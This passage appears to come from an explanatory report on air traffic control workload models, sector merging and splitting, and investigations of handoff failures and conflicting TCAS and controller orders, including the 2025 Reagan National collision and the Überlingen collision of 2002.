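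That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because Welch and colleagues tuned the scoring to reach the percentile they wanted. Comparing the four-part model with a version that counted only handoffs is more informative. The four-part model's capacities were on average 5.6 aircraft above the observed peaks, compared with 17 for the handoff-only version. It matched the peak exactly 415 times, compared with 47. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the two versions had different target percentiles and the four-part model had more values to adjust. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the other kinds of work matter.

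The 2013 paper also shows how a sector's throughput changes with its size. Throughput is highest, at about 120 aircraft an hour, in sectors of around 5,000 cubic nautical miles. It falls to about 50 in sectors of 2,000 cubic nautical miles, where conflicts take up the controller's time, and to about 70 in sectors of 80,000, where recurring tasks do. Small sectors can still be worth having because several side by side provide more routes through a busy area. Large sectors save staff where traffic is light, and their lower throughput matters little there.

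A more serious problem is that different mixtures of work can produce almost the same capacity. Welch and colleagues found a range of solutions in which average capacity changed by only 2 per cent, while conflict work fell by 34 per cent and handoff work rose by 24 per cent. The three papers' estimates of the time a handoff takes, at 15, 28 and 14 seconds, show the same uncertainty. The model is therefore better for predicting how many aircraft a sector can take than for explaining what keeps its controllers busy, and the benefit of a particular cut depends on the latter.

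For most sectors, the traffic counts are weak evidence of how much traffic the controllers could have managed, because only about a tenth of sectors ever reached the limit in the FAA's old rule. In those that did, the rule itself may have kept traffic from going higher. Welch, Andrews and Post (2010), in *Validation of EnRoute Capacity Model with Peak Counts*, also fitted each centre separately and found that the values differed significantly for most centres. An organisation that borrowed this method would therefore need its own measurements.

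Cutting along the flow still gives more capacity with either the 2007 or the 2008 values. This follows from the formula as long as handoffs take some time and the traffic runs lengthwise. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the extra capacity from the second team varies between about eight and 11 aircraft.

### Merging and splitting during a shift

Traffic varies over the day, and the best division of airspace at noon may waste staff at midnight, so supervisors merge sectors when traffic is light and split them again when it picks up. The FAA's old alert rule was least helpful for these decisions because its formula covered only single sectors. Hanson and colleagues found no guidance on setting alert values for split or combined sectors, although the FAA allowed higher values for combined ones.

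The 2007 model shows both why merging is attractive and why it can go wrong. With five aircraft in each of the two halves cut across the flow, each team is busy for 34 per cent of its time, by the same calculation as before. If one team takes over both halves, it is busy for only 45 per cent, because the background work no longer happens twice and the handoffs between the halves disappear. The merger frees one team and leaves the other with plenty of spare time.

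Now suppose traffic doubles to ten aircraft in each half. Two separate teams would each be busy for 73 per cent of their time, which is still under the limit. A single team would need 107 per cent of its time, so it could not keep up. Because conflicts grow much faster than traffic, the merged team's comfort with ten aircraft gives little idea of how it will cope with 20.

Changing the partition also takes work, because somebody has to brief the incoming controller, who then has to build up a picture of traffic already in motion. *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013), a survey of methods for designing sectors by computer, describes a method by Bloem and Gupta that accounts for this. It scores each arrangement on workload, adds a penalty for every sector that wasn't there in the previous time step, and looks for the lowest total. The penalty keeps it from changing the sectors for only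 a small improvement.

Supervisors have to decide to split a sector before its controller is overloaded, because an overloaded controller has the least time to brief a colleague. The FAA recommends setting its sector alerts to look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, which gives supervisors time to find staff and move the traffic over while it is still manageable.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

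On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. One controller in the airport's tower was doing two jobs at the time.

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States. It describes a tower with a local control position for aeroplanes landing and taking off, and a helicopter control position for helicopters passing through. The positions divided traffic by type of aircraft rather than by territory, because both types shared the same airspace. Under the tower's procedures, the positions were normally supposed to be separate on weekdays between 10:00 and 21:30, but the supervisor could combine them after considering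 traffic, weather, staffing and other factors. On the day of the collision, they were combined at 15:40 and were still combined when the aircraft collided at about 20:48. The tower staffed them separately for about an hour and 20 minutes that day.

The number of aircraft on the controller's frequencies rose and fell during the last 20 minutes:

| Time before the collision | Aircraft | Of which helicopters |
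|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

Including the moments in between, the total ranged from seven to 12. The controller told investigators that he had begun to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had about ten aircraft. He thought about asking for the positions to be split, but then a helicopter left and the traffic seemed manageable again. He said he would have asked if he had received two more helicopters.

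In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress the Board's full analysis of what followed. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a procedure called visual separation. He agreed, then turned to other aircraft. In those last two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, and radio calls took up 60 per cent of his time, compared with 49 per cent over the last 18 minutes. The 60 per cent excludes any planning, scanning or talking to colleagues between calls, so he clearly had little time to spare. The 80 per cent limit can't be used to judge his workload, because it applies to en route teams and he was a tower controller.

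He had meant to go back and warn the jet's crew about the helicopter, but never did. About 20 seconds before the collision, after an automatic conflict alert, he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it. Part of that instruction didn't reach them because somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button at the same moment. The crew again said they had the aircraft in sight. When the jet and helicopter collided, the controller was talking to an airliner that had called him three times.

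Combining the positions had put the traffic under one controller but left it on two radio frequencies. Wilson (2026) explained to the Board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that helicopters kept their own frequency so that the tower could separate the positions again more easily. Pilots on both frequencies could hear the controller, but helicopter and aeroplane pilots couldn't hear each other. They therefore couldn't wait for each other to finish speaking, and twice in the last two minutes before the collision the airliner's call overlapped with one from a helicopter. Keeping separate frequencies made the positions easier to split again, but it lost some of the shared awareness that merging might have brought.

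### Why nobody split the positions

Three certified controllers and a trainee were on break that evening, and the supervisor agreed that the tower had enough staff to separate the positions. Homendy reports the Board's finding 11, that a lack of staff did not cause the decision to combine them.

The supervisor didn't think a split was necessary. He remembered the tower working one helicopter at a time in the hour before the accident, although four or five were on frequency for much of the last 15 minutes. He had been working in the tower for more than four hours, including more than two as supervisor. Under their union agreement, controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the agreement doesn't cover supervisors. The Board concluded that his long time on position and his complacency had probably reduced his alertness. An assistant was there to help the local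 controller watch for conflicts, but in the last moments before the accident she was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

So the split depended on either the controller or the supervisor noticing that it was needed. The controller was busiest when he should have asked for it. He also judged his workload by the traffic in front of him, and a brief drop reassured him. By the time he had 12 aircraft, 90 seconds remained, which was hardly enough to fetch a colleague from a break and brief them. The supervisor had time to think about a split but had lost track of how much traffic there was.

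The case for combining the positions was reasonable. Controllers told the NTSB that working them together spared them the "back and forth" of coordinating with each other, and one said it helped him build a bigger picture of the traffic. But another pointed out that it forced a controller to keep dividing their attention. The argument for combining is especially strong at this airport because the danger was a conflict between the two groups of aircraft. With separate positions, one controller would have handled the helicopter and another the jet, and the conflict would have crossed the boundary between their responsibilities.

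But the tower's procedures already dealt with that boundary by making the helicopter controller responsible for keeping helicopters apart from arriving and departing aeroplanes, so it was clear who had to act for each such pair. A separate helicopter controller would have had five helicopters to follow, leaving seven aeroplanes to the local controller. One person who can see both sides of a conflict has an advantage over two who must talk to each other, but only if that person has time to watch both sides.

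In findings 16 to 18, the Board concluded that keeping the positions combined throughout the evening had increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance and his awareness of the traffic. It also found that with separate positions, the helicopter crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory", and that the volume and complexity of the traffic meant the positions should have been separate at the time of the accident. Nobody can know whether a second controller would have noticed the conflict sooner, or whether an earlier warning would have helped a crew who apparently believed that they could see the jet.

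The combined positions contributed to the accident but were not its main cause. The probable cause statement in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, its failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It later lists the workload of the combined positions as an additional cause, along with the lack of any process for assessing risk as it changed during the shift. Splitting the positions would have given the controllers a better chance of catching a conflict that the design of the airspace had made likely.

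The Board couldn't establish why anyone had combined the positions that afternoon. The tower had once required supervisors to log when they combined or separated positions, and in January 2023 it began requiring them to record the reason too. It stopped requiring the times in June 2023 and the reasons in June 2024. Without those records, managers also had no easy way to see how often supervisors had made exceptions to the rule.

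The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require all towers to log each time a position is combined with local control, and the reason. It also called for limits on how long supervisors can work without relief, and for a tool to help them assess risk when deciding whether to combine or split positions. The log wouldn't help an overloaded controller in the moment, but a supervisor who had to write down a reason at 15:40 might have been more likely to check hours later whether it still applied.

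## What have investigators found where aircraft passed between controllers?

In most of the cases below, some controller was responsible for the aircraft throughout, at least formally. But that controller either believed something false about the flight or could not talk to its pilots.

### The collision over Zagreb, 1976

On 10 September 1976 a British Airways Trident and an Inex-Adria DC-9 collided at 33,000 feet near Zagreb, then in Yugoslavia. All 176 people aboard died. The Trident was flying from London to Istanbul, and the DC-9 was taking German holidaymakers from Split to Cologne.

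The Zagreb centre divided its airspace by altitude. One controller worked the middle sector, from 25,000 to 31,000 feet, and another worked the upper sector above it, where the Trident was cruising at 33,000 feet. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 YU-AJR, Friday 10 September 1976*, which summarises the official investigation, the DC-9's crew called the middle-sector controller at 10:03, and he later cleared them to climb to 35,000 feet. The climb would take the DC-9 into the upper sector and through the Trident's altitude, so he needed the upper-sector controller's consent.

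Accounts differ on whether he got approval for the DC-9's climb. In one version, his assistant carried the aircraft's paper strip to the upper-sector controller, who waited for another aircraft to pass and then approved the climb. In RAF Jever's *British Airways Flight 476*, a retelling on a website about a former air force station, the assistant pointed at an unlabelled mark on the screen and took an impatient nod for a yes. Neither version is well documented. In both, the agreement was informal and came at least four minutes before the DC-9 reached the upper sector. The upper-sector controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to look for a replacement who was late.

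At about 10:12 the DC-9 climbed through 31,000 feet. The middle-sector controller told the crew to call the upper sector and to put their transponder on standby. A transponder answers radar signals with a code, which the computer uses to label the aircraft on the screen. The controller wanted to free the code for another flight. But the upper-sector controller had not yet identified the DC-9, and without the code it appeared on the upper-sector screen as another unlabelled mark. According to RAF Jever, the upper-sector radar would have shown the label if the crew had left the middle-sector code on.

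| Time | What happened | Who knew of the climb | Who could instruct the DC-9 | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10:07 | Middle sector clears the DC-9 to 35,000 feet | Middle sector, and perhaps upper | Middle sector | Middle sector |
| About 10:12 | The DC-9 enters the upper sector and leaves the old frequency | Middle sector, and perhaps upper | Nobody | Upper sector, going by altitude |
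| 10:14:04 | The crew call the upper sector, passing 32,500 feet | Both | Upper sector | Upper sector |
| 10:14:22 | The upper-sector controller tells the crew to stop climbing | Both | Upper sector | Upper sector |
| 10:14:41 | The aircraft collide | | | |

For two minutes nobody could instruct the DC-9, and the controller whose airspace it had entered may not have known that it was climbing. The crew called 37 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were between eight and nine nautical miles apart, judging by the headings and speeds in the two accounts.

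The controller's radar showed the Trident at 33,500 feet, 500 feet above its true altitude. The DC-9's crew had just reported 32,700 feet, so stopping their climb there seemed to leave a gap of 800 feet. He told them, in Serbo-Croatian, to hold their present altitude. They asked which altitude he meant, and by the time they levelled off they were at 33,000 feet, the same altitude as the Trident. The Trident's British crew would not have understood the exchange if they had heard it. A better instruction might have saved both aircraft. Saying nothing might not have, because at its average rate of climb since leaving the middle sector, the DC-9 would have come within a few hundred feet of the Trident's altitude anyway.

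Yugoslavia investigated the accident twice. The official investigation, as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, listed "improper ATC operation" among the causes and also faulted both crews for not listening continuously to the radio and not looking out. According to The Press' *New report on air disaster* (1982), a second inquiry annulled the first report and blamed irregular communication between the centre and the crews, including the DC-9 crew's failure to make contact on the new frequency after leaving the old one. By then a court had jailed the upper-sector controller and the authorities had pardoned him.

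The dispute about the pilots matters less for handoff design than it did for the people involved. Even if the DC-9's crew called late, the procedure relied on their call alone to alert the upper-sector controller to the aircraft. Agreeing to a climb is also different from accepting an aircraft. The FAA's current rules on identifying an aircraft before it crosses and on keeping its label on the screen would each have given the controller a better chance of seeing the danger before 10:14.

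### Gol flight 1907, 2006

On 29 September 2006 a Gol Boeing 737 flying south-east from Manaus collided at 37,000 feet over the Amazon with an Embraer Legacy business jet coming the other way. The 737 lost part of a wing and crashed, killing all 154 people on board. The Legacy was damaged but landed. Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA, led the inquiry (CENIPA, 2008). The NTSB took part because an American company owned and operated the Legacy and American firms had built the 737 and the avionics in both aircraft.

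The Legacy was on its delivery flight from São José dos Campos, near São Paulo, to Manaus. Its flight plan called for 37,000 feet as far as Brasília, 36,000 after that, and 38,000 on the last part. Beyond Brasília, aircraft normally flew at even thousands of feet going north-west and odd thousands going south-east. But the clearance the crew received before take-off mentioned only 37,000 feet, and they understood it to apply all the way to Manaus. A flight plan is only a request until a controller approves it, so someone at the Brasília centre needed to tell them to descend.

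The sector 5 controller handed the Legacy over early, at 15:51, when it was still south of Brasília. The crew called the next controller, who was working sectors 7, 8 and 9 together, and reported that they were level at 37,000 feet, which he acknowledged. Four minutes later they flew over Brasília, where they were supposed to descend under the flight plan, but neither the crew nor the controller mentioned the descent.

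The centre's software then made the omission harder to see. Each aircraft's label had a field for the altitude that controllers had assigned. As the Legacy passed Brasília, the software put the planned altitude, 36,000 feet, in that field, although nobody had assigned it. For seven minutes the label also showed the true altitude from the Legacy's transponder, so a controller could have seen that the two numbers didn't match. At 16:02 the transponder stopped transmitting, probably because one of the pilots had switched it off without realising. The radar could still estimate the aircraft's height, but too roughly to distinguish 36,000 feet from 37,000.

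| Brasília time | What happened | What the controllers believed | Who could instruct the Legacy | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:51 | The crew call sector 7 | 37,000 feet, correctly | Sector 7 | Sector 5 until the boundary, then sector 7 |
| 15:55 | The Legacy passes Brasília and stays level | The label gives 36,000 as the assigned altitude | Sector 7, but the controller doesn't call | Sector 7 |
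| 16:02 | The transponder stops | 36,000 feet | Sector 7, but the controller doesn't call | Sector 7 |
| After 16:02 | A new controller takes over sector 7 | 36,000 feet, as his colleague has told him | Unclear, since nobody tries until 16:26 | Sector 7 |
| 16:26 to 16:53 | Brasília calls the crew repeatedly | 36,000 feet | Nobody | Sector 7 |
| Before the boundary | Brasília passes the flight's details to the Amazonic centre | 36,000 feet, now at both centres | Nobody | Brasília, until the boundary |
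| 16:57 | The aircraft collide near the boundary | | | |

By now the altitude of 36,000 feet from the flight plan had passed from the software to one controller, then to his relief, and then to another centre. Each recipient assumed that the previous one knew it was correct. The figure also made the situation look safe, because if the Legacy was at 36,000 feet, it would pass the required 1,000 feet below the airliner, which was at 37,000.

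From 16:48, the crew were also trying to reach the controllers. They heard one of Brasília's last calls, which told them to contact the Amazonic centre, but they didn't catch the whole frequency, and nobody heard them when they asked for it again. Neither aircraft's collision-avoidance system gave a warning. These systems use transponders to find other aircraft, and the Legacy's transponder wasn't transmitting, so its own system had stopped working and the airliner's couldn't detect it.

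CENIPA and the NTSB agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how much weight to give them. AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008) names a botched clearance, an hour-long communications failure and the disabled transponder as CENIPA's main elements, and notes that the report came with an NTSB dissent. According to AeroSafety World (2009), CENIPA concluded that both the Legacy's pilots and the controllers lost awareness of the situation. CENIPA also criticized the pilots' preparation for the flight and their failure to notice that the transponder was off.

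The NTSB argued that both crews had followed clearances that put them on the same airway at the same altitude in opposite directions. It therefore concluded that the cause was a combination of individual and institutional failings in air traffic control, and that the loss of the transponder contributed. It also criticised the software for showing a planned altitude in the same place and form as an assigned one.

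The NTSB's emphasis seems more useful for understanding handoffs, because the system let controllers pass on a planned altitude as a fact. Better-prepared pilots might have asked about the descent at Brasília, and a working transponder would probably have prevented the collision, but neither would have corrected that flaw. CENIPA's criticism of the pilots still matters, because only they knew for certain that the Legacy was at 37,000 feet.

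A less serious case in 2015 began much the same way. An Embraer 170 of the Polish airline LOT stopped sending a transponder signal while the Bucharest centre was controlling it. SKYbrary's *E170 / F900, en-route, east of Varna Bulgaria, 2015* reports that the controllers there did not try to talk to the crew and never transferred the flight to the next sector. At least 20 minutes passed before a NATO surveillance aircraft reported unidentified traffic where the airliner should have been.

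A LOT aircraft passed 0.9 nautical miles from a business jet at the same altitude in Bulgarian airspace, according to the final report from Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport. The LOT crew were still on Bucharest's frequency and had reported their position at the boundary. The Sofia controller responsible for that airspace could see the aircraft on radar but could not identify it or contact it by radio, because nobody had handed the flight over. Controllers at Bucharest could apparently have called the crew at any time, but a controller can stop paying attention to an aircraft when its label disappears.

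### Northwest flight 188, 2009

On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 from San Diego to Minneapolis flew past its destination after more than an hour without radio contact. Nobody was hurt. Each new controller had received nearly everything a handoff should transfer, except the ability to talk to the pilots.

According to the NTSB, the crew checked in with the second of the Denver centre's sectors on their route at 18:46:28. About ten minutes later, that sector's controller completed an automated handoff to the third sector and told the crew to change frequency. They didn't answer, so he repeated the instruction. At 18:57:01 the first officer read the new frequency back correctly. The flight data recorder shows that nobody on the flight deck pressed a microphone button again until 20:12:46, almost 76 minutes later. The pilots had become absorbed in a conversation unrelated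 to the flight.

The third sector's controller had accepted the aircraft on the computer, so it appeared on the screen with the right label and altitude. But acceptance showed only that one controller had taken the flight from another, not whether the pilots had called. The NTSB found no system-wide procedure for recording that a controller had told a flight to change frequency, or that its crew had made contact. Controllers had once used paper flight-progress strips to record and confirm these steps with each other without speaking. The automated handoff transferred an aircraft's identity efficiently but had no standard place for this information.

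As a result, the flight crossed two Denver sectors whose controllers didn't realise they had never spoken to it. Both were preparing for a shift change, and neither mentioned the missing contact when briefing their relief, so the flight looked normal to the new controllers. Almost half an hour after the flight's last transmission, the next sector's controller finally recognised that it was out of contact.

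Controllers had earlier chances to notice. According to FlightGlobal's account of their recordings, controllers in three Denver sectors gave three more instructions to change frequency over a 20-minute period, and the crew answered none of them. A pilot is supposed to read such an instruction back, so each silence was evidence that nobody was listening. After a radio check, the last of the three controllers asked the Minneapolis centre whether the flight had "come over" to its frequency, and learned that it hadn't. About 45 minutes after the last contact, one Minneapolis controller told another that the flight had no radio. The second asked a different Northwest crew to try to reach the pilots.

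Controllers may have been slow to worry because short losses of contact are common. SKYbrary's *A320, en-route, Denver CO USA, 2009* reports that investigators thought this might have made controllers and managers complacent. A pilot who misses a call has usually just set the radio wrongly, and treating each case as an emergency would waste a lot of effort. But a flight in serious trouble may look the same for the first few minutes. The FAA's head, Randy Babbitt, said afterwards that controllers should alert air defence officials five to ten minutes after losing contact with an aircraft, according to MPR News (2009). The controllers in this case had waited much longer.

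The NTSB judged that the procedures for handing flights between sectors and for responding to lost contact were inadequate. During the investigation, the FAA described its efforts to keep controllers aware of each flight's communication status, but the NTSB did not consider them sufficient. The communication-status item that the FAA added to its relief checklist in 2011 addresses the part of the problem that arose at the shift change, but it doesn't by itself reveal a missing call in the middle of a shift.

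The A320 was out of contact for about ten minutes longer than the Legacy had been over Brazil, but two differences probably protected it. Its transponder kept working, so controllers knew exactly where it was and could keep other traffic away, and they had its correct altitude.

### When a sector changes hands

Aircraft can also come too close while their pilots are on the right frequency and answering every call. On 26 November 1975, an American Airlines DC-10 and another airliner nearly collided near Carleton, Michigan. The NTSB's *Near Midair Collision* (1976) mainly faulted the radar controller, who had not separated the two aircraft when he first became aware of the possible conflict. Controllers had changed over about a minute before the near miss, and the report listed their incomplete briefing as a contributing factor. An oral briefing can easily leave out a conflict that the outgoing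 controller has noticed but not yet acted on, because there is no instruction or record for the incoming controller to find.

Merging two sectors creates a similar risk. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report PGT992/CFG667* describes two aircraft that came within 400 feet vertically and 1.4 nautical miles horizontally of each other while controllers were merging one upper sector with its neighbour. Both crews had been in unbroken radio contact with the responsible controller, and the merger didn't require them to change frequency. The Condor crew was already climbing on the advice of its collision-avoidance system when the controller intervened. Supervisors who merge and split sectors during a shift therefore face a risk from the change itself, even when the merged sector's traffic would be well within one controller's capacity.

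### The hotline to the Pentagon

A direct telephone line linked the tower at Reagan National Airport with controllers at the nearby Pentagon helipad. It stopped working in March 2022, and the FAA didn't notice for more than three years.

The failure became public at a Senate hearing on 14 May 2025, when Franklin McIntosh, the FAA's deputy chief operating officer, confirmed it in answer to a question from Senator Ted Cruz (Hernandez, 2025, *A hotline between the Pentagon and DCA airport hasn't worked since 2022*, NPR). According to Fortune (2025), the FAA learned of the problem only after the Army resumed helicopter flights in the area and a near miss occurred. The FAA therefore did not know the line was dead when the jet and the Army helicopter collided over the Potomac in January.

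There is no good reason to think that the dead line contributed to that collision, since the tower controller was talking to the helicopter's crew by radio. McIntosh also said that civilian and military controllers could still reach each other by ordinary landline. The fault probably lasted so long partly because people who could get through another way had little reason to report it. But a landline call takes longer, and a hotline is meant for when a few seconds matter. The FAA insisted that the line be repaired before helicopter flights around the airport could resume.

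Neither tower's daily work required anyone to find out whether the line worked. Because an emergency channel isn't tested by constant use, someone has to test it deliberately and someone has to be responsible for the result. A dead telephone line was also among the many failures behind the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany.

### Four types of failure

The main cases fall into four types, according to what went wrong first.

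| Case | Type of failure | What the controllers lacked | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb, 1976 | Transfer without acceptance | An upper-sector controller who had identified the DC-9 | Requiring identification before the aircraft crosses |
| Gol 1907, 2006 | A false record passed on | The Legacy's true altitude | Comparing the record with the crew's own report |
| Northwest 188, 2009 | Unconfirmed contact | Evidence that the crew had called | Marking each flight as "told to switch" or "has called" |
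| Pentagon hotline, 2022–2025 | A dead channel | A working direct line | Testing the line regularly |

The types overlap. The DC-9 over Zagreb was also out of contact for two minutes, and the Legacy's controllers couldn't reach its crew when they finally tried. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one type may do nothing for another. Over Brazil, for example, a stricter handoff with a careful read-back would have changed little. The receiving controller would have repeated "36,000 feet" and the sender would have confirmed it, even though the altitude was wrong. A read-back confirms that a message arrived intact, but controllers can only verify the message itself by checking it against the aircraft.

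In three of the four failures, an expected event didn't happen: a pilot didn't call, a controller didn't identify an aircraft, a telephone couldn't ring. People are poor at noticing such things when they are busy, and no alarm sounded in any of the three. The remedies in the last column make the missing event visible, for example by showing that a flight is still marked "told to switch" after two minutes. They require some attention on every flight, including the great majority where nothing is wrong. Handoffs already take up a good part of en route controllers' time, so a check that the computer can make would burden them much less than one that adds another phone call.

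This handful of cases, from four decades and several countries, can't show how often handoffs fail. Investigators look into flights that ended in a collision, a near miss or a public embarrassment, and in each case here a transfer went wrong. If each of the FAA's 44,360 daily flights changed controllers only five times, that would make about 80 million handoffs a year in the United States alone. Measuring the failure rate would require counting the faulty handoffs among ordinary flights, including those that a controller or pilot corrected within a minute.

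The outcome is also a poor measure of how bad a handoff was. Northwest 188 was out of contact for longer than the Legacy, but nothing was in its way. Over Brazil, modern navigation kept both aircraft so close to the centre line of the airway that they collided. If the Legacy had been a few hundred feet to one side, the same controllers would have passed on its false altitude in the same way, but perhaps only a short incident report would have recorded it.

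## What happens when two overseers give opposite instructions?

Large airliners carry a second overseer, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose orders can contradict the controller's. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and orders the crew to climb or descend if one is about to come too close. On 1 July 2002, a controller ordered an airliner near the German town of Überlingen to descend just before its TCAS ordered it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and collided with an aircraft whose crew had obeyed its own TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

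### A monitor in the cockpit

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains how TCAS works. The system sends radio queries to the transponders of other aircraft and uses the time each reply takes to calculate that aircraft's distance. The reply normally includes the altitude. Once a second, TCAS recalculates how long the other aircraft will take to reach its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, a warning ("traffic, traffic") sounds when that time drops below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds, if the vertical gap will be too small, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilots should react within five seconds and then climb at 1,500 feet a minute.

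If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate to order one crew to climb and the other to descend. This protects the aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite of what its system orders.

In 2002 neither overseer had a direct way to receive the other's orders. TCAS took no input from controllers' radio calls. It could in principle have sent its advisories to controllers automatically, but nobody had activated that function. Only the pilots received both sets of orders, and they had about half a minute to choose between them.

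### The collision near Überlingen

The Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The other aircraft, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The Zurich centre controlled both, because Germany had delegated that part of its airspace to Switzerland. At about 21:15 UTC (23:15 local time), one of the two controllers on the night shift went to a lounge to rest. Controllers there had done this on quiet nights for years, and management tolerated it (a Swiss court later convicted four managers).

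The remaining controller worked at two workstations, rolling his chair between them. From one he controlled the upper airspace, and from the other he guided a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen on a different frequency. Neither controller had known about the Airbus when the break began. Pilots on the two frequencies couldn't hear each other, so they sometimes called at the same time, as they did at Reagan National in 2025.

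Technicians were also changing the centre's sector layout that night. The work put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning and, from 21:23, cut off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The backup telephone system then developed a fault. The controller's seven attempts to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus took up much of his attention.

At 21:30:11 the Tupolev's crew called to report that they were at 36,000 feet. The 757 had levelled off at the same altitude 21 seconds earlier, 64 nautical miles away, and the two were converging at right angles. The controller didn't notice. The BFU calculated that he had until 21:33:49 to separate them with a normal descent, but he acted a minute later.

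Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose airspace the 757 was due to enter, saw the danger before the Zurich controller did. Their computer raised an alarm at 21:33:24, and from 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to phone Zurich on the direct line. They heard a busy signal and later a ringing tone. Nobody had told them about the maintenance. By the time the line was working again, the Zurich controller was trying to separate the aircraft, and he didn't answer. Even if the line had been working, he would have had only 13 seconds to take the first call and order a normal descent, although a faster descent could have started later.

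The Karlsruhe controllers could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, which the pilots might not have been listening to. But their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they couldn't reach him. The rules had no exception for a controller who didn't answer. Requiring coordination is usually a good rule, because it stops two controllers from giving one aircraft contradictory instructions.

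| Time (UTC) | Orders and messages | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives a traffic warning in both aircraft | Both stay level |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | The Tupolev's crew prepare to descend |
| 21:34:56 | His call ends; TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend | Both start to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order | The Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
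| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the 757 to descend faster | The 757's crew comply |
| 21:35:19 | The 757's crew report a "TCAS descent" | The controller doesn't hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster | The Tupolev keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's pilots were already pushing the nose down when TCAS ordered them to climb. The co-pilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the order, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call ended the discussion and seemed to confirm the decision to descend. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left.

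Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and the 757's descent didn't appear on it until eight seconds before the collision.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either overseer's solution would probably have worked on its own. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories. If the 757 had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed.

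The rules gave the Tupolev's crew poor guidance. Their flight manual called visual lookout and the correct execution of controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The crew couldn't satisfy both when the controller's instruction conflicted with the advisory. The 757 operator's manual stated more clearly that a crew should never manoeuvre against an advisory, and guidance from Europe's joint aviation authorities had said since 1998 that an advisory should take precedence. The BFU found the regulations as a whole "incomplete and partially contradictory" and listed them among the systemic causes, alongside the management of the Zurich centre. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguity in the international rules had led national regulators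 and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

### The same contradiction over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in much the same way. A Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo while a DC-10 approached from South Korea at 37,000 feet. Aviation Safety Network reports that a trainee controller noticed the conflict and meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but told the 747 instead. Immediately after, TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

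The DC-10's crew followed their advisory, while the 747's captain followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. According to SKYbrary, the captain could see the DC-10's contrail and believed that the controller had taken the whole traffic situation into account. Jeziorski, a journalist who covered the incident, cites Japanese press reports that the trainee's supervisor had also used a wrong flight number. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* records that a late manoeuvre by the 747's crew avoided a collision but caused 100 injuries on board.

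The two aircraft carried 677 people. *Japan Debates TCAS When Controllers Err* (Sekigawa, 2002) described a report on the incident that was causing public concern in Japan in late July 2002, four weeks after the collision in Germany.

In both cases the crew had already accepted the controller's order when the advisory contradicted it. Both crews could reasonably suppose that a controller with a radar screen had better information than a device in the cockpit. But one controller had addressed the wrong aircraft, the other had placed the approaching aircraft on the wrong side, and the pilots had no quick way to discover either error.

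### Why a fixed order works

Pilots must now follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) by BAZL, Switzerland's civil aviation regulator. Under international procedures that predate Überlingen, once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions. But this works only if the controller hears the report. The 757's crew did not report until 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report.

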